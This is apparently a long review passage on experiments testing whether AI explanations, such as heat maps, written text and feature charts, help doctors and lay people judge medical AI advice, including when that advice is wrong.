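Across all cases, the four displays led to about the same accuracy because opposite effects offset each other. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heat map. If the text was also rated high, they were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the mistaken AI than with no explanation.

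Text had the opposite effect when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with heat maps, because they followed the AI despite its flawed explanation. Overall, participants agreed with the AI in 67.3 percent of cases when it supplied text, compared with an average of 63.8 percent for the other displays.

Explanation quality affected participants' accuracy less for text explanations than for visual ones. Participants seem to have relied on a heuristic, giving more weight to the presence of a fluent explanation than to its content. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text's assertive or humanlike tone may be responsible.

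Flaws in heat maps were easier to spot. A map that highlighted an irrelevant area could expose a mistake, but a bad map could also make people reject good advice. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when a good map accompanied wrong advice or a bad map accompanied correct advice.

Text combined with a heat map worked best when good explanations came with correct advice and poor explanations came with wrong advice. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than without explanations and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. One likely reason is that readers can check the text and the heat map against each other. If the text describes fluid at the bottom of the left lung but the heat map highlights the top of the right, at least one of them is wrong.

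Doctors can't know in advance whether an explanation is the helpful type, because they would need to know whether the advice is right. A hospital could estimate how often the quality of the explanation matches the correctness of the advice by having radiologists rate a sample of cases, as Kayser and colleagues did. In their data, wrong advice generally came with poorer explanations, which is encouraging. But they chose the images to include a wide range of explanation quality, so the proportions may differ in practice.

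The participants' preferences would have been a bad guide to choosing a display. On average, they ranked text alone highest and heat maps lowest, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate by design. Looking at more material also took longer, with the average decision taking 36 seconds without an explanation and 43 seconds with both text and heat map.

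Many of these comparisons use only some of the cases, and the main results are not adjusted for the number of tests, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The AI was also wrong more often than a hospital would probably accept. Newer language models write much better explanations, but that alone may not make doctors' decisions safer, because in this experiment medically sound text did the most harm when it accompanied wrong advice.

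### Melanoma explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The most favourable evidence comes from systems whose explanations use the specialty's own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that detects features dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features typical of it. The doctor sees the names of the features and outlines showing where they are.

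Unlike an ordinary heat map, this display names the features used as evidence as well as showing where they are. The system also uses this list of features to calculate its diagnosis. A dermatologist who can't find the named feature in the outlined area has a good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but still can't see how the neural network detects each feature.

In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that the clinicians identified correctly.

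| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnosis alone improved the clinicians' accuracy by about six points. Adding an explanation improved it by less than one more point, which was not statistically significant. But the explanation raised their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent and their trust in the system's decisions by 18 percent.

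More trust may well have been justified on average, because the system's balanced accuracy on test images was 81 percent, better than most of the clinicians achieved alone. But there is no sign that the explanations helped them recognise its mistakes. Their agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The increase may be due to chance, but given the interval, any reduction was probably too small to be useful.

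In the last phase, the system indicated whether it was certain of its diagnosis, but the clinicians' average trust score was almost the same when it was certain (6.95) as when it wasn't (6.96). Their trust varied far more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis. Across the two phases with AI, the average score was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. When they agreed, trust was very slightly higher if the system named the same features that the clinician had chosen earlier.

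A later experiment did find an improvement in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw the AI's diagnosis alone, then went through the same images again with explanations added. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, a statistically significant difference. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

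The explanations may have worked better this time because the researchers simplified the task. The dermatologists only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. They saw only the system's highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier version listed every feature it detected, including doubtful ones. The classifier was also more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5 percent on test images from the same sources as its training data.

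An improvement of 2.8 points is small for an individual doctor: less than half an image out of 16. All the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round, so some may have improved because they were looking at each image again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have influenced the second, but cite research showing that physicians have a limited memory for medical images. If half of the participants had started with explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from that of a second look.

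Even if the explanations caused the improvement, the dermatologists may have improved just by following the AI more often. In the 753 cases used to compare eye movements, they agreed with it 85.5 percent of the time without explanations and 87.4 percent with them. If the AI performed as well on these images as on the whole test set, it was more accurate than the average dermatologist, so agreeing with it more often would have raised their accuracy even if they were no better at checking it. That would still benefit patients, but it would not protect them when the AI fails. On images from another clinic, the AI's balanced accuracy was only 76.9 percent.

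Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. Without explanations, they made an average of 14.2 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 19.6 when it didn't. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Explanations therefore added a similar number of fixations in both situations, perhaps partly because there was more on the screen to look at.

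Doctors looked more closely when the AI disagreed with them, with or without explanations. This is reassuring when the doctor's first impression is right and the AI is wrong, but not when both make the same mistake. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations.

The new classifier's explanations are also less closely tied to its diagnoses. To improve accuracy, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis, which could learn from images without annotated features. The two outputs share most of the network, but the listed features no longer determine the diagnosis. A dermatologist could therefore confirm every feature on the screen without having checked what produced the diagnosis.

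### The wider evidence on medical imaging

Reviews report mostly positive results. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies on explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features improved understanding and diagnostic accuracy. But 22 found that the format matters, and that some explanations added to clinicians' workload or encouraged them to rely on the AI too much. Some studies are in both groups, so the same explanation may have both helped and done harm.

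Ud Din and colleagues grouped the results of their 51 studies by the outcome measured. For each outcome, the table includes only studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the safety row covers studies of whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. It contains just six studies, and their results are mixed. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86 percent of the time, even in cases that the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The two positive results came from displays designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives, not from ordinary heat maps.

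In the trust row, an increase in trust counts as positive whether or not the AI deserved it, so those results are less encouraging than they look. The results for diagnostic decisions are more relevant to patients, but improvements attributed to explanations may have come from the AI's prediction.

In one of the review's own examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 and then to 88.5 percent. Ud Din and colleagues list the total increase of 6 points as a positive effect on decisions, but 5.2 of those points came before the neurosurgeons saw any heat map. The remaining 0.8 points, about seven of 875 readings, were not statistically significant. The heat maps led neurosurgeons to change some of their answers, but 31 percent of those changes were wrong.

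The neurosurgeon study is among the more reliable ones. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias and about 60 percent as having a high risk, mostly because few clinicians took part (the median was ten). In a study that small, one or two unusual participants can decide the result.

Two other low-risk studies also give little support to the idea that more explanation improves diagnosis. In one, 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed explanations. The added detail made them less accurate than they were with the simplest version of the AI and made the output harder to understand, while their trust stayed about the same. In the other, 45 emergency physicians used a COVID-19 classifier with Grad-CAM maps on real patients. The classifier was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses because of it.

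In another of the eight studies, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the explanations. Surveys that ask clinicians whether an explanation was clear may therefore overstate how helpful it is. After using a tool for months, doctors might learn to read its explanations better or recognise its typical faults, or they might instead stop looking at the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to tell.

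## Does medical expertise protect against wrong advice?

Clinicians in these experiments accepted a lot of wrong advice, but people without medical training might have accepted even more. Liao and Sundar's example of imagined app users suggests this, since the doctor judges an explanation by its content while the patient is impressed just to be given one. To test this, researchers have to give AI advice to people with different amounts of training.

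Xu and colleagues did this with photographs of skin. They recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, and each person judged 12 photographs. Everyone saw one of the four displays described earlier: a prediction with only a confidence score, or one with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and the AI was right about 10 of each person's 12 photographs. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first, for conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right in about 79 percent of these cases.

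*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the largest gain among lay people was about 13 percent and the largest loss about 21 percent. Both figures match the preprint.

### Lay people gained and lost most from written explanations

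With AI advice, lay people's average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, an AI that gave written explanations would have to be right in about 61 percent of cases to do lay people more good than harm, compared with about 63 percent for one that gave only predictions. The explanations therefore mainly made people follow the AI more, and made little difference to how accurate it had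 to be.

Nearly all the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy on melanomas, which are dangerous to miss, rose by only 0.5 points.

Lay people also seem to have paid little attention to what the text said. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, a written explanation still raised accuracy by 11.7 points more than a heat map did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published study, that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

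### Physicians had few right answers to lose

The physicians' results were very different. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5 percent of cases without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points with any display, and no change was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice and describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall".

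Predictions alone helped physicians most, raising their accuracy by 25.8 points, and predictions with written explanations helped least, raising it by 17.7 points. The 8.1-point difference has a confidence interval of −4.4 to 20.7, so the explanations may have made the advice less useful or made no difference.

The claim that physicians resist wrong advice is weaker than it looks, because wrong advice lowers accuracy only when people give up right answers, and the physicians started with only 11.5 percent right. Lay people with written explanations lost about 30 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong, assuming they started at the average accuracy of 69.7 percent. If physicians had been as easy to mislead, their accuracy would have fallen to about 8 percent. About 38 physicians used each display, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so the drop would have been about three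 right answers per display, which the experiment could easily have missed.

Clinicians who are more accurate on their own can lose more accuracy when a model gives them wrong advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without a model, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used a biased one.

Accuracy also does not reflect some cases in which physicians follow wrong advice. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician first diagnoses ringworm, and the AI suggests eczema. If the physician switches to eczema, accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. This could not happen in the lay task, which had only two possible answers.

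The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 16.1 percent of cases without AI and in about 60 percent with it. They could hardly have improved that much without often adding the AI's diagnosis to their lists. Resilience would mean that they seldom added it when it was wrong, but these accuracy figures don't show how often they added a wrong one.

Lead author Orson Xu's explanation, quoted by Zewe, is that clinicians start from their own diagnosis and use their knowledge to test the AI's. In this experiment, though, their own diagnosis was usually wrong. But a physician can rule out eczema, for example, without knowing what the patient has, so the explanation may be partly right.

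The physicians' confidence is better evidence for the value of expertise. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation rose to 0.49, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. So the physicians may have used the explanations to judge how sure they should be, even though the explanations didn't improve their diagnoses.

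### Are some people more deferential than others?

Comparing physicians with medical students is fairer, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with more expertise in skin disease were also less often deferential.

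But this measure depends on how often a person is right unaided. Take someone who never looks at the AI and has a probability p of answering correctly. If the AI makes k mistakes, this person will still count as deferential with a probability of

(1 − p)ᵏ

because that is the chance of getting all k of those cases wrong. A lay person who is right 70 percent of the time and sees two wrong predictions has a 9 percent chance of being counted as deferential while ignoring the AI. For a physician who is right 11.5 percent of the time, the chance is 78 percent with two wrong predictions and 69 percent with three.

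A small difference in skill could therefore produce the whole gap between students and physicians. If everyone ignored the AI, and students were right 8 percent of the time and physicians 12 percent, 85 percent of students and 77 percent of physicians would still count as deferential after two wrong predictions. Students may well defer more than physicians, but this measure can't distinguish deference from lack of knowledge.

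The same problem affects the claim that deferential people are weaker diagnosticians. Before seeing any advice, deferential lay people were right 65.8 percent of the time and other lay people 72.5 percent. Among physicians the gap was 19.4 points, and deferential physicians also did worse on a short test of reasoning puzzles. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. This is plausible, since someone who doesn't know the answer has little reason to reject the AI's. But part of the gap follows from the definition, because a skilled person is more likely to be right when the AI is wrong, and so less likely to be classed as deferential.

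If deference is a lasting trait, the same people should defer again on other days and other tasks. Two or three wrong predictions in one session are too few to show whether they do, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 12 images per person may not reveal individual patterns. A cleaner measure would take the cases where a person first answers correctly and the AI is wrong, and calculate how often the person switches to the AI's answer.

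### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In half the conditions, participants judged each photograph without the advice and then again with it. In the other half, they saw the advice from the start, then judged the photograph a second time after it was hidden. All participants had therefore seen the same information by their second judgement.

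Seeing the AI first made no clear difference to final accuracy. Physicians who saw it first were 2 points less accurate, with a confidence interval from 9.1 points less to 5 points more. But seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential participants in most conditions. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the condition with written explanations.

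This comparison is less vulnerable to the problem with the measure because the physicians who saw the AI first were chosen at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. But the groups were very small, with 153 physicians divided among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each. A 19-point increase is therefore about four people.

If the effect is real, physicians' resistance to wrong advice depends partly on whether they have formed their own view before seeing it. Columbia DBMI calls this the firewall's "weak point", and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. A written explanation may be especially influential when physicians read it first, because a phrase such as "irregular border" can shape how they see an ambiguous image.

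### Physicians who kept to a wrong classification

A doctor who can't judge a single output may still learn from experience whether a system works well. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. The participants treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, using a drug of unknown effectiveness. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive.

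For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

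| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In both experiments, the physicians treated far more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and after 60 outcomes they still believed that the drug worked better for those patients. When the drug worked, patients labelled less sensitive would have been less likely to recover because fewer of them were treated. At these treatment rates, about 14 of the 30 would recover, compared with about 19 of the 30 labelled highly sensitive.

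The physicians' own decisions made the error harder to notice. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. At a recovery rate of 70 percent, they would have seen about 19 treated patients recover in the highly sensitive group and 12 in the other. Someone who remembers how many recovered but forgets how many were treated will conclude that the label was right. The average physician also left only about three patients in the highly sensitive group untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug.

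The evidence on the useless drug was easier to interpret, at least for patients labelled less sensitive. The average physician treated 11 of these patients, of whom about 8 would recover, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 would recover. The recovery rates were the same, but the physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet users without medical training. The two sets of experiments can't be compared precisely, but medical training clearly didn't remove the error. Doubts about the AI didn't remove it either. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the classification less reliable followed the labels about as closely as those who considered it more reliable.

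It may have been sensible to follow the labels at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested, and doctors learn to respect established classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. But they argue that the recovery rates should have affected the final ratings, where the physicians judged only how well the drug had worked.

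The experiments also can't show that the physicians believed the labels because they came from an AI, since no group got the same labels from a human colleague or worked without labels. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the AI may have had little to do with the high ratings for the useless drug. The AI's labels do account for the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, because the groups differed only in their labels.

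Doctors in practice have medical histories, test results and colleagues to consult. But they usually see outcomes later and less reliably than these physicians did, and their decisions affect which outcomes they see. A doctor who gives a treatment mainly to the patients an AI recommends it for will rarely find out how the other patients would have done with it.

### Ten clinicians and one model

The averages in these studies don't show how widely individuals differed, but Nicolson and colleagues reported results for each person. In their study of the prototype model for estimating fetal age, the ten clinicians, mostly sonographers, each judged 65 ultrasound images three times, at least a day apart. They did so once alone, once with the model's estimate, and once with the estimate and its explanation.

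The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The further improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

When shown the explanations, six of the ten clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The clinicians also differed greatly in how often they agreed with the model, meaning that their estimate fell within its range. One clinician's agreement rose from 49 percent of cases without explanations to 98 percent with them, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Two agreed with the model every time in both rounds.

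Because the model was more accurate than the clinicians, those who followed it more would tend to improve whether or not they understood the explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent, and their estimates became 7.1 days more accurate. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 percent. Their estimates became 4.4 days less accurate, and they wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But a third clinician also improved by 7.1 days, with agreement rising only from 29 to 37 percent. They wrote that the model had shown them where to look, so the explanations may have improved their own reading of the scans. Practice could also have helped, since it was their third time through the task.

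Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's estimate with each clinician's unaided estimate to find out whether the clinicians relied on the model at the right times. Let y be the true age, m the model's estimate, and p₁ and p₂ the clinician's estimates before and after seeing m.

- The clinician relied on the model if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|, i.e. if the new estimate is closer to the model's.
- The model was better if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|, i.e. if its error is smaller than the clinician's unaided error.

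Reliance is appropriate if a clinician relies on the model when its estimate is better than their own first estimate, and doesn't when it is worse. Relying on a worse estimate is over-reliance, and not relying on a better one is under-reliance. For example, if a fetus is 210 days old, the clinician's first estimate is 190 and the model's estimate is 205, then moving to 200 is appropriate reliance, because the clinician moved toward the more accurate estimate.

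This measure accounts for the clinician's own skill, unlike the label that Xu and colleagues used. It also works for estimates that are never exactly right. But it depends on whether the clinician had good reason to move towards the model's estimate, not on how accurate the final estimate is. Suppose the true value is 210, the clinician first estimates 205 and the model estimates 216. The model's estimate is slightly further from the truth, so moving towards it counts as over-reliance, even if the clinician ends up at exactly 210.

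By this measure, the clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8 percent of images without explanations and 69.2 percent with them, but the difference was not significant. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model's estimate was better than the clinician's. If it was better for 75 percent of the images, a clinician who always moved towards it would score 75 percent without judging whether it was better. With explanations, the clinicians ignored a better estimate (under-reliance) about twice as often as they followed a worse one (over-reliance).

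The explanations didn't increase trust either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could easily be due to chance. Over the whole study, the clinicians' average comfort with the idea of using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly at each stage.

Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head and other structures, and nobody trains to do it by eye. These clinicians knew the anatomy but were not experts at the task, like the primary care physicians diagnosing rare skin diseases. Doctors who are sure of their own judgement may respond differently to advice, but they also need it less.

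Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict which clinicians benefited from explanations, but with ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong link. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved more (a correlation of 0.74 in magnitude). However, the clinician whose accuracy fell most had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the fetus's age.

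## How do doctors use explanations at work, and what makes them adopt a system?

Researchers need to know the right answer to count how often doctors catch wrong advice, but many treatment decisions don't have one. When a patient with sepsis has low blood pressure, one intensive care doctor may give fluid through a drip, while another starts a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Nobody can find out how the patient would have done with the other treatment. To study AI advice in such cases, researchers ask doctors to think aloud, measure how much it changes their prescriptions, or track their eye movements.

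### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 intensive care clinicians advice from a working copy of the AI Clinician, a well-known model that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. The model had learned from the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, it places a patient in one of 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results. For each group, it estimates how well patients do after each of 25 treatments (five levels of fluid combined with five of vasopressor) and recommends the treatment with the highest estimate. At the time, nobody had tested the model on patients under treatment.

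Each clinician made decisions about four patients taken from real records. They had no AI for the first. For the second they saw a recommendation in words, and for the third they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth they saw a different chart, which compared five treatments by the model's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with common practice.

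Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart, and said it did more for their confidence. But their decisions hardly changed. They made the same choice as the AI about 42 percent of the time whichever display they saw, up from 33 percent when they hadn't seen its recommendation. With 24 decisions per display, that increase is about two decisions.

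Even the 42 percent agreement rate overstates the AI's influence. About 30 of the 72 decisions made with AI matched its recommendation, but according to the transcripts, clinicians completely changed their plan to fit it in only 12. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Not influenced by AI | Recommendation adopted in full |
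|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Clinicians who ignored the AI settled on a treatment early and then criticised the recommendation, if they mentioned it at all. Some became less sure of their decision but kept to it. The three in the "consider" group either followed the AI completely, usually when they were unsure, or overruled it completely. The two who always accepted something from the AI were both attending physicians, the most senior grade, so inexperience doesn't explain why they deferred to it.

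Half of the clinicians negotiated with the system's advice. They might accept the fluid but not the vasopressor, or agree with the plan but change the dose. One would have given fluid first and added the vasopressor only if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. Sivaraman and colleagues consider this the closest to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and could override parts of the advice for specific reasons. But the study can't show that their patients would have done better. The model also scores the two drugs in combination, so a clinician who follows half of a recommendation gives a different treatment, which may have a lower score.

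The negotiators made the most use of the charts, but not always to examine the model's reasoning. One dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few clinicians had done so with similar patients. Another rejected a recommendation because it was unclear why a low level of urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, should favour fluid over a vasopressor. The SHAP chart could not have clarified this, because it explained why the model had put the patient in a particular group, not why it recommended one treatment over another for that group.

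Many clinicians saw examining the patient as the obvious way to check the advice. Eleven said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or the effect of raising the patient's legs, which shows whether more fluid is likely to help. The model had no access to these results, so a doctor who gets them is testing the recommendation against new evidence. This is a stronger check than judging whether a list of features sounds sensible.

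Clinicians also compared the advice with treatment guidelines and their own habits. Eight expected the AI to follow the guidelines, and one said "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI" after it unexpectedly suggested starting a vasopressor. Some of this criticism was justified, because the developers had divided past doses into equally common levels, which made the middle level of fluid only 75 millilitres over four hours. One clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her". But an AI that must agree with existing practice can't improve on it, and some evidence favours giving vasopressors earlier than these clinicians were used to.

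Calibrated trust should also vary with the case, since a model may be reliable for some patients and not for others. But most of the clinicians approached the AI with a fairly fixed level of trust or scepticism, whatever type of patient they were treating.

### Do explanations change what doctors prescribe?

A larger experiment with advice from the AI Clinician also found that explanations made little difference to decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with a chart of the most important features.

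| Advice shown | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | Time per case (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The shift is the average distance between the doses doctors chose with advice and the doses doctors chose for the same patients without it. It was statistically significant for the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not for advice from other doctors. Because the shift counts movement in either direction, it shows that the AI influenced doctors but not whether their prescriptions improved.

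Doctors spent only about four seconds longer on a case when the AI's dose came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. They probably didn't study the explanation charts for long. Several said the listed features seemed physiologically implausible, yet on average the explained advice changed doctors' doses about as much as the unexplained advice. Explanations may have reassured some doctors and put off others, with the two effects offsetting each other in the average.

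The doctors' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. They rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the advice that came with explanations any more closely than the rest. Enthusiasm for AI and years of experience also made no clear difference to how closely doctors followed the AI. A hospital therefore couldn't have used a questionnaire to identify the doctors the system would influence most.

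Explanations don't reliably change opinions of a system. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a tool that helps decide whether cancer patients with COVID-19 need to be in hospital. The 23 participants judged five invented cases with the tool's score alone, then five with the score and an explanation. Most found the score display easy to interpret, and the explanatory charts were no harder, but adding the explanation didn't significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding.

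Two of the ten patients needed to be in hospital because of complications of cancer or its treatment, which the tool doesn't take into account. A chart of contributing features includes only information the model uses, so it can't show this omission directly, and the doctor has to notice it. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations had mixed effects on over-reliance. They reduced automation bias in some respects but strengthened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, in some participants.

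### Did looking longer lead to better decisions?

If doctors use explanations to catch dangerous advice, they should look at the explanations more when the advice is dangerous. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses. They prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could change their prescriptions. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

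The physicians noticed when the AI's advice was unsafe. Their gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times, compared with 704 times when the advice was safe. Nearly all of the additional looks were at the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation rose by about 25 percent, from 75 to 94. This increase was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

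The researchers measured the AI's influence on each prescription as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

The influence score measures how far a physician moves from their first prescription toward the system's recommendation. If a physician first prescribes 200 ml of fluid per hour, sees a recommendation of 400 and settles on 250, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Low scores are desirable when the advice is unsafe.

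In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, looking longer did not predict better decisions. If careful looking helped physicians reject unsafe advice, those who looked more should have had lower scores when the advice was unsafe. The study found no strong evidence of such a link, or of one when the advice was safe. With only 19 physicians, it could have missed a moderate link. Gaze is also hard to interpret, because someone may look at a chart for a long time while checking it, being persuaded by it or failing to understand it.

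Physicians also rated the explanations' usefulness, giving them an average of 3.2 out of 4, but those who rated a type of explanation highly hadn't looked at it more than those who rated it lower.

The physicians' final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kg per minute away from unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from safe ones. An unsafe dose is likely to be far from what a physician would prescribe anyway, so some of this difference would have appeared even if nobody had looked at the AI screen. Physicians' rejection of bad advice therefore explains at most part of the difference.

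A related simulation, in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), gives better evidence that doctors can catch dangerous advice. Physicians were open to the AI's influence, changing their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after seeing its suggestion. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but they didn't stop every unsafe one. Again, they didn't look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe. They may have known from the patient's condition alone that a dose was dangerous.

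*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) describes a team building a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want to know how the model worked, but the clinician they worked with wanted to compare its prediction with her own judgement, since she would be accountable for the decision. In one case, she and two colleagues examined an infant and were confident that it showed no signs of the condition, and the AI estimated the risk at 8 percent.

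### What clinicians say would make them trust a system

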